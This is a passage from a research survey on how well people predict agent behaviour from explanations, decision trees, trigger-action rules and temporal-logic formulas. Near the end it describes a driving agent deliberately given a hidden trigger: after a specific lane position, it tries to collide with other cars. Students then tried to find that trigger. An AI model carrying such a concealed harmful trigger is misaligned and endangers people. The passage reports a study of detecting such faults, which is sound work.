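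The agents were a medic and an engineer on a simulated rescue mission in a grid of 20 rooms. The medic rescues victims, and the engineer clears rubble. Twenty-nine participants, mostly university students, watched an animation of an agent's moves and predicted the next one. They then read an explanation and predicted again. The study used four kinds of text:

- **Path:** the language model's explanation, based on the path through the tree.
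- **State:** the language model's explanation, based on examples of the agent's states and actions.
- **Template:** the conditions on the path, written out without a language model.
- **Human:** an explanation by a human expert.

People were significantly more accurate with Path texts than with State texts, Template texts or no explanation. They did about equally well with Path and Human texts, although the comparison was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

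The paper shows the number of correct predictions for each condition in a chart and gives the size of the differences as odds ratios. (The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.) Its main text and appendix attach the same three ratios to different comparisons:

| Path compared with | Odds ratio, main text | Odds ratio, appendix |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.0 | 14.2 |
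| State | 14.2 | 18.1 |
| Template | 18.1 | 4.0 |

The appendix is probably right. Participants made about four times as many predictions without an explanation as with any one kind of text, so the comparison involving those predictions should have the smallest standard error, and it does only in the appendix. An odds ratio of 14.2 is very large. For example, it would raise the share of correct predictions from 30% without an explanation to about 86%.

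The Template texts contained the tree's actual conditions, but these can be hard to use. One example path in the paper has 32 conditions, and 29 of them are negative, such as "engineer is not in room (3, 2)". None of them identifies the engineer's room. An expert explained the same decision by saying that the engineer is in room (0, 2) and may be moving east to clear rubble in room (2, 2). Given how much negation slowed people down in the animal survey, it isn't surprising that participants here did better with a summary.

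As in the driving study, people's preferences did not match how accurately they predicted. They showed no significant preference for Path texts over State texts, even though they predicted much better with Path texts. They preferred Human texts to Path texts but were not significantly more accurate with them. In interviews, some participants accepted State texts that didn't fit the agent's strategy, because the explanation could have been true of some other policy.

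### How closely the trees matched the agents

Zhang and colleagues report each distilled tree's fidelity to the original policy:

| Agent's behaviour | Medic | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Explore every room first | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| Clear rubble and rescue victims as they are found | 87.1% | 96.4% |
| Follow a fixed route | 100% | 100% |

Their system produces a text only when the tree and the policy agree on the current action, so it never explains an action that the agent didn't take. The tree and the policy can still disagree on the next action, which participants had to predict. For the exploring engineer, the tree was wrong about one action in six.

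### What a single path leaves out

A reader with the full tree can work out the action for any state. A text about one decision contains at most the conditions on one path, or three of the seven tests in a complete tree of depth three. For the invented car, such a text might be: "The car is slowing down because another car is close ahead and the left lane is occupied." If the other car then leaves the highway, a reader with only this text has to guess the next action, while a reader with the tree can follow the other branch to SPEED UP or MOVE RIGHT.

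People can often make a good guess about an agent's next move if the text reveals its goal. An engineer heading for rubble two rooms to the east will probably move east again. But once the engineer has cleared the rubble, that goal no longer helps people predict the next move, and the conditions that determine the next goal may be on a different path.

Zhang and colleagues found this problem when they had GPT-4 predict an agent's next action from its own explanation. For agents that cleared rubble and rescued victims as they found them, GPT-4 predicted correctly 80% of the time with Path explanations when the agent was still on its way to a goal. When the current action would complete the goal, it was correct only 40% of the time, compared with 65% for explanations written without any information from the tree. Each figure comes from only 20 cases.

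The researchers don't break down the human results this way, so it is unclear whether people had the same difficulty. If they did, their accuracy would depend heavily on when the experimenters stopped the animation, and questions about agents halfway to a goal would make these texts look more helpful than they would be to someone supervising a whole mission.

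## Predicting what rules do over a sequence of steps

To predict what a robot will do over a whole mission, its supervisor has to work out which action the rules select, how that action changes the world, and then what the rules select given the new values. Studies of home automation and of formal rules about time show that people often misjudge when a rule takes effect, when its effect ends, and what else it allows. These studies are only indirect evidence about control policies, because in none of them did people predict several steps of a learned tree or program.

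### Three steps by hand

Suppose the warehouse robot has no load, its battery is at 21% and the obstacle is 3.5 m away. As before, a forward move covers one metre and every step uses one percentage point of battery. The rule list is STOP if the distance is below 1 m, else CHARGE if the battery is below 20% and there is no load, else FORWARD.

| Step | Battery | Distance | Reading the rules | Action | Next state |
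|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 3.5 m | Neither condition holds | FORWARD | 20%, 2.5 m |
| 1 | 20% | 2.5 m | 20% is not below 20% | FORWARD | 19%, 1.5 m |
| 2 | 19% | 1.5 m | The second rule matches | CHARGE | ? |

With the tree version of these rules, a reader who is given the state in the last row needs three comparisons to find the action. Working it out from the first row takes seven comparisons and four subtractions, and the reader also has to keep the current battery level and distance separate from the old ones. The last cell is empty because the rules don't include the charger's position or how fast it charges.

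People can misunderstand the rules or the environment. Someone who reads "below 20%" as "20% or below" makes a rule error and predicts CHARGE at step 1. Someone who thinks a move uses two points of battery makes an environment error. They calculate 19% at step 1 and also predict CHARGE, even though they read the rules correctly.

An experimenter who records only the predicted actions can't tell these two people apart. Asking them for the battery level and distance at every step would reveal the difference. Showing them the true state before each question would remove environment errors. The single-state studies of cart-pole, highway driving and Ms. Pac-Man did roughly this.

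Scoring is also harder than for a classifier. A person who wrongly predicts that the robot will go to the charger at step 1 will imagine it in the wrong place at step 2, and may then apply the rules correctly from there. Comparing each prediction with the true trajectory counts that one mistake repeatedly, while comparing it with what the rules would do from the state the person imagined counts it once.

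### How small errors add up

People classified 97.6% of inputs correctly in the survey of animal trees. If someone read a policy this accurately at every step, and their errors were independent, the chance of getting $n$ steps in a row right would be $0.976^n$:

$$0.976^{10} \approx 78\% \qquad\qquad 0.976^{50} \approx 30\%$$

This calculation assumes that the person always knows the state. Ten actions have nine changes of state between them. If people also predicted 97.6% of those correctly, the ten-step figure would fall to $0.976^{19}$, or about 63%. The figure is also very sensitive to the starting accuracy. At the 77% that Friedler and colleagues' participants scored on trees, only 7% of ten-step predictions would be completely right, even if the person always knew the state.

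Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and this could mean that many more people get every step right. Suppose nine people in ten never make a mistake and the tenth gets 76% of steps right. The average is still 97.6%, but about 91% of people would get all ten steps right and 90% would get all fifty. As long as each person's own errors are independent, differences between people always raise the share of perfect runs for a given average accuracy.

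A policy also tends to repeat the same decision. A robot crossing an empty hall uses the same leaf at every step, so someone who has read that leaf correctly once will probably do so again. They may not even need to trace each step. If the robot moves forward until its battery drops below 20%, they can work out the step at which it turns back, as programmers can with a simple loop.

Many mistakes about the state also don't change the predicted action. Thinking the battery is at 65% when it is at 64% makes no difference, because both are far from the 20% threshold. The mistake matters only near 20%, where it makes the prediction one step early or late. If only perfect runs count, that person fails even with 49 of 50 actions right. This standard is too strict for a robot heading to its charger, but it may be reasonable for a car about to brake.

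Even if errors are dependent, the ten-step figure can't be much worse than 78%. With an error rate of 2.4% per step, at most 24% of ten-step runs can contain an error, even if no run contains two. The figure could be much lower only if people were less accurate at each step, which is quite plausible. The animal questions were easy, and each came with a correct table of features. People predicting a trajectory have to supply the features themselves, from memory or on paper, and they may get tired. A misreading such as "20% or below" will also recur every time the robot reaches that threshold.

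### Events and lasting states

Many people write rules that run over time to control the lights, heating and locks in their homes. This is called trigger-action programming, and each rule has the form "if this happens, then do that". IFTTT, a popular online service, is named after the phrase "if this then that".

Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, pointed out that the "this" in "if this, then that" can be an event that happens at one moment, such as the doorbell ringing, or a state that lasts for a while, such as rain. Actions also differ in how long they last. Sending an email is over at once, brewing coffee takes a while and ends by itself, and a light that a rule turns on stays on until something turns it off.

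In their first study, 60 people recruited through Mechanical Turk read short rules and chose when the action would start and end. About half had never programmed, and 54 of the 60 had never heard of IFTTT. They predicted only part of a trajectory, the timing of one action, and did not have to track a state from step to step.

| Trigger | When the researchers expected the action to start | Answers that agreed |
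|---|---|---|
| One event | When the event occurs | 76% |
| One state | As soon as the state becomes true | 37% |
| An event and a state | When the event occurs, if the state is true | 85% |
| Two events | Practically never | 7% |
| Two states | As soon as both are true | 30% |

The remaining answers are not all errors. The researchers judged answers against the interpretation they considered logical, not against a running system. For the rule with two events, "If it turns 10:00 am and the doorbell rings", 55% said that the action would occur if both happened at exactly the same time. That is logically correct, even if the two events will hardly ever coincide. Some people may also have allowed for ordinary delays. Of the 60 participants, 53 expected a rule about 10:00 am to start exactly on time, but only 38 expected this of a rule about the doorbell.

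The disagreement about states is harder to explain away. For the rule "If it is raining and it is between 3:00 - 4:00 pm", 38% thought the action could start at any time while both conditions were true. Someone who reads the rule this way can't tell at which step the action will happen, so they can't predict the states that follow it either.

People also disagreed about when an action ends. In 56% of answers, people expected the lights to stay on after an event turned them on, compared with only 33% when a state turned them on. (In the article's text, the 33% are people who thought the light would turn off, but in its chart they are people who thought it would stay on.) Many people evidently expected the lights to go off when the rain stopped, although the rule has no instruction to turn them off.

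Huang and Cakmak then had 42 other people build rules in an interface modelled on IFTTT before answering questions. For a rule that turns the lights on if you arrive home and it is between 6:00 and 11:00 pm, they asked participants what happens if you get home at 5:00 pm. The lights stay off, because the arrival is over before the period begins. Only 57% got this right. Another 19% expected the lights to come on at 6:00 pm, and 24% at some time between 6:00 and 11:00 pm.

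In the first study, 85% of answers gave the expected meaning for rules that combine an event and a state. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the people and the wording were different. The tasks also differed. Participants in the first study only had to pick a description of when such a rule applies, while those answering the 5:00 pm question had to apply one to events in a particular order. The gap suggests that someone can pick the right description of a rule and still get the sequence wrong. Many participants seem to have read "I arrive at home" as "I am at home".

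The expectation that actions undo themselves also affected the rules people wrote. One task was to keep the heating off unless the temperature outside was below 40 °F. Thirty-three people wrote a rule that turned the heating on below 40 °F, but only six of them added a rule to turn it off again. Without that second rule, the heating would have stayed on after the first cold night.

### What this means for a rule applied at every step

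A control policy checks its rules again at every time step, so their conditions all describe states. The warehouse robot's CHARGE rule means "charge as long as the battery is below 20%", rather than "when the battery drops below 20%, go and charge".

Suppose the unloaded robot reaches the charger with 15% battery, charging adds five points per step, and there is open space ahead. After one step the battery is at 20%, the CHARGE rule no longer applies, and the robot drives off. One move later it is at 19% and turns back. Someone who thinks CHARGE runs until it is finished, like brewing coffee, would expect the robot to leave with a full battery. They could still correctly answer every question about a single state of this policy, because they misunderstand how long an action lasts, not which action comes next.

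The home-automation results may overstate this problem for control policies. Much of the disagreement came from the word "if", which can introduce either an event or a state. With a policy, an experimenter can explain in one sentence that it chooses again at every step. Zancanaro and colleagues (2022) found some evidence that such explanations work, as people who were told explicitly how a system evaluates and activates its rules were better at spotting rules that would not work as intended.

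Changing the wording of rules is a less certain remedy. A second, qualitative study by Zancanaro and colleagues suggested that using "when" for events and "while" for states helps people tell the two apart. In *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, a study of 85 non-programmers, participants liked this wording, but "when" may have been no better than "if" at helping them recognise an event.

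### Predicting rules that don't work as intended

Brackenbury and colleagues (2019), in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, identified ten kinds of bug involving the order in which things happen, timing, and mistaken expectations about the system. They then asked 153 people to predict what a series of ready-made rules would do. Half of the rules contained one of these bugs. Systems differ in how they treat events and states, so each person saw rules that followed one convention about time. For most of the ten kinds, people found it harder to predict correctly what a rule would do when it contained the bug.

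Part of the reason may be that people predict what a rule is meant to do instead of working through what it does. When a rule works as intended, both methods give the same answer, so researchers can tell them apart only with a faulty rule. A test of a control policy that includes only sensible behaviour could therefore overstate how well people can predict the policy. Supervisors most need to predict the cases where the policy does something its designers did not intend.

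People also have trouble finding faults when they look for them. McCall, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*, asked 447 people to identify undesirable patterns in home-automation rules, correct errors, and write general policies for a home to obey. In one such pattern, two rules have the same trigger, but one locks a door and the other unlocks it. A decision set needs a tie-breaking function to resolve this kind of conflict, but here the door's final state depends on which rule runs last.

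In some scenarios more than 90% of participants wrote a suitable policy, and in others nobody did. Participants also did not always mind the patterns that security tools flag. An average over all the scenarios would therefore be a poor guide to any particular home. Participants checked and wrote rules rather than predicting what rules would do over a sequence of steps, so the study shows how much difficulty depends on the case but does not measure prediction accuracy.

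### Always, eventually and until

Engineers who want to state how a machine should behave over time often use temporal logic, a formal language for claims about sequences. Its most common operators are "always", "eventually" and "until". All three of these statements are true of the robot's three steps in the table above:

| Statement | What it requires | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| always (distance ≥ 1 m) | The condition holds at every step | 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5 m |
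| eventually (CHARGE) | The condition holds at one or more steps | CHARGE at step 2 |
| (battery ≥ 20%) until (CHARGE) | CHARGE occurs, and the battery is at 20% or more at every step before it | 21%, then 20%, then CHARGE |

"Until" is stricter than in everyday English. If the robot never charged, the last statement would be false even with a full battery throughout.

Signal temporal logic adds numerical measurements and time limits. For instance, a formula can require that a vehicle's height stay below 1.69 at all times between 470 and 491. Researchers have used algorithms to learn such formulas from data, and many describe the formulas as interpretable by humans.

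In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked for evidence behind that description. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed or assumed people could interpret temporal logic. None had tested this on anyone other than its own authors.

### Checking every plan that a formula allows

Siu and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment with 62 adults from the general public and from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses mathematics to specify and verify systems. Participants saw the starting position of a grid-based capture-the-flag game and a formula that restricted the blue team's plans. The blue team had to reach the flag and bring it home without running into the stationary red players.

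Participants decided whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win. They could answer that the formula was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed a losing plan. Each person judged 30 of the 60 cases, and each case showed the formula in its original symbols, as indented English text, or as a decision tree.

This is a form of verification, but it covers all the trajectories that a formula permits, which is hard. Suppose the warehouse robot's formula is "always (distance ≥ 1 m) and eventually (CHARGE)", and a plan succeeds if the robot reaches the charger before its battery runs out. The plan FORWARD, FORWARD, CHARGE satisfies the formula and succeeds. Waiting until 1% of the battery is left and then setting off also satisfies the formula, but it leaves the robot stranded. A reader who stops at the first good plan will wrongly call the formula valid.

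Participants got 45% of cases right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give 33%, and always answering "valid" would give about 50%, because half of the formulas in the pool were valid.

Participants tended to call formulas valid, so they were right more often than not about valid formulas but wrong more often than not about formulas that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for a single winning plan instead of considering every plan the formula allowed. In a safety check, this is the worse kind of error, because it means approving a formula that permits a failure.

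The format made no significant difference to accuracy, and the paper gives no separate scores for symbols, text and tree. After the experiment, participants tended to prefer the text slightly. The text version contained no unfamiliar symbols, so notation can't be the whole problem. Trees helped in the classification experiments because each input follows one path. Here the tree's conditions apply to whole plans, so the reader still has to answer the same question about every possible plan.

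Accuracy was not significantly lower on more complicated formulas, though errors tended to rise slightly with length and depth of nesting. The formulas had between 17 and 49 symbols. Scores were already so close to guessing that they could not have fallen much further.

### Training, feedback and confidence

Everyone in the capture-the-flag experiment read an explanation of the notation and the game, then answered practice questions in each format, with feedback after every answer. They achieved the 45% after this training. Because everyone practiced, the experiment can't show how much the practice helped.

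People who were more familiar with formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was only 0.28, and scores varied a lot among the 13 participants the researchers classed as familiar. Siu and colleagues also describe earlier work by Vinter on experts in the specification language Z, in which years of experience predicted correct interpretation better than type of training did. Short courses helped people read the specifications but not interpret them correctly.

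Experience did not make people better at recognising their own mistakes. The familiar group was highly confident, and no less confident when wrong. The others were slightly more confident when right, but the difference was too small to be useful. But the business students in the 2011 comparison of tables, trees and rules could tell which questions were difficult. A supervisor who double-checks only the answers they feel unsure about would catch errors in the students' task but miss most of them here.

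Checking one trajectory is easier than checking all of them. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from Greenman and colleagues, who had asked people whether one particular sequence satisfied a formula. Accuracy was higher than in the capture-the-flag game. But these participants were students on a logic course and researchers who knew temporal logic, and they chose between two answers instead of three, so the task explains only part of the difference. Like the participants in the capture-the-flag game, they had more trouble when the correct answer was "no".

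This is encouraging for control policies in one respect, because a policy without randomness, in a known environment, produces just one sequence of actions from a given starting state. A formula may allow any number of the possible sequences, and with three actions there are 27 of these over three steps and 59,049 over ten. The 45% is therefore a poor estimate of how well people would predict a policy's next few steps. It is more relevant to someone who wants to know whether the policy is safe from every possible start.

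### Matching a description to a clip

Lay people did much better in Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), a study of *ASQ-IT*, a tool for searching recordings of an agent's behaviour. A user describes how a clip should begin and end, and can add a constraint on what happens in between. The tool turns this description into a temporal-logic formula and finds matching clips. The agent was a neural network that drove a car on a four-lane highway. Participants never saw the network's internal workings.

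The researchers recruited 40 people online and excluded two who finished suspiciously quickly. After about ten minutes of training, which included quizzes they had to pass, participants answered six multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Two questions asked which query would produce a given clip, two asked which query fitted a written description, and two asked which description fitted a query. About 90% of people answered correctly on four of the six questions, and participants did better than guessing on all six.

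These participants matched a trajectory to a description and did not have to predict a trajectory. Someone who watches a clip of a car moving from lane 1 to lane 4 already knows how it ends. The menus also hid the notation from users and limited them to a few patterns. The results are therefore good evidence that lay people can handle simple statements about time, but not that they can predict what an agent will do.

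Two problems caused about 90% of the mistakes. Some people confused being behind another car with having one behind them, which is an error about a single moment. Others misunderstood the constraint on the middle of the clip, most often by ignoring it. In one question, all four options fitted the beginning and end of the clip, so people needed the constraint to choose between them. People apparently found it easier to think about the beginning and end than about everything in between, which is what "always" and "until" describe.

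The operators are easy to get wrong in writing too. The article's worked example for "always lane 1" chooses between two sequences and wrongly picks the one in which the car leaves lane 1. Its formal definition of "until", unlike the usual one, also requires the first condition to hold at the step where the second becomes true. By that definition, "(battery ≥ 20%) until (CHARGE)" would be false of the warehouse robot, because its battery is at 19% when it turns back. Participants worked with menus, so neither problem affected their answers.

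### Finding the moment when behaviour changes

In a second experiment, Amitai and colleagues had 13 graduate students look for a fault in an agent driving a car. The agent drove normally until its car was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and from then on it tried to collide with other cars. The same traffic situation could lead to different actions depending on whether the trigger had already occurred, so no question about a single state could reveal the fault.

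Eight students searched for clips with ASQ-IT, and five watched a fixed selection that another program had chosen as important. After two sample videos, two of the eight and four of the five had the exact trigger among their guesses. By the end, four of the eight gave it as their final answer, but only one of the five did. Three students with the fixed selection had replaced the correct answer with a vaguer one, and the group complained that they couldn't get the clips they needed to test their ideas.

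With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the first author sat with each participant throughout. Students with ASQ-IT could ask for clips that began with the suspected trigger, see whether the collisions followed, and then ask for similar clips without that trigger. Choosing the starting state let them check one condition at a time as they worked out a rule from the trajectories.
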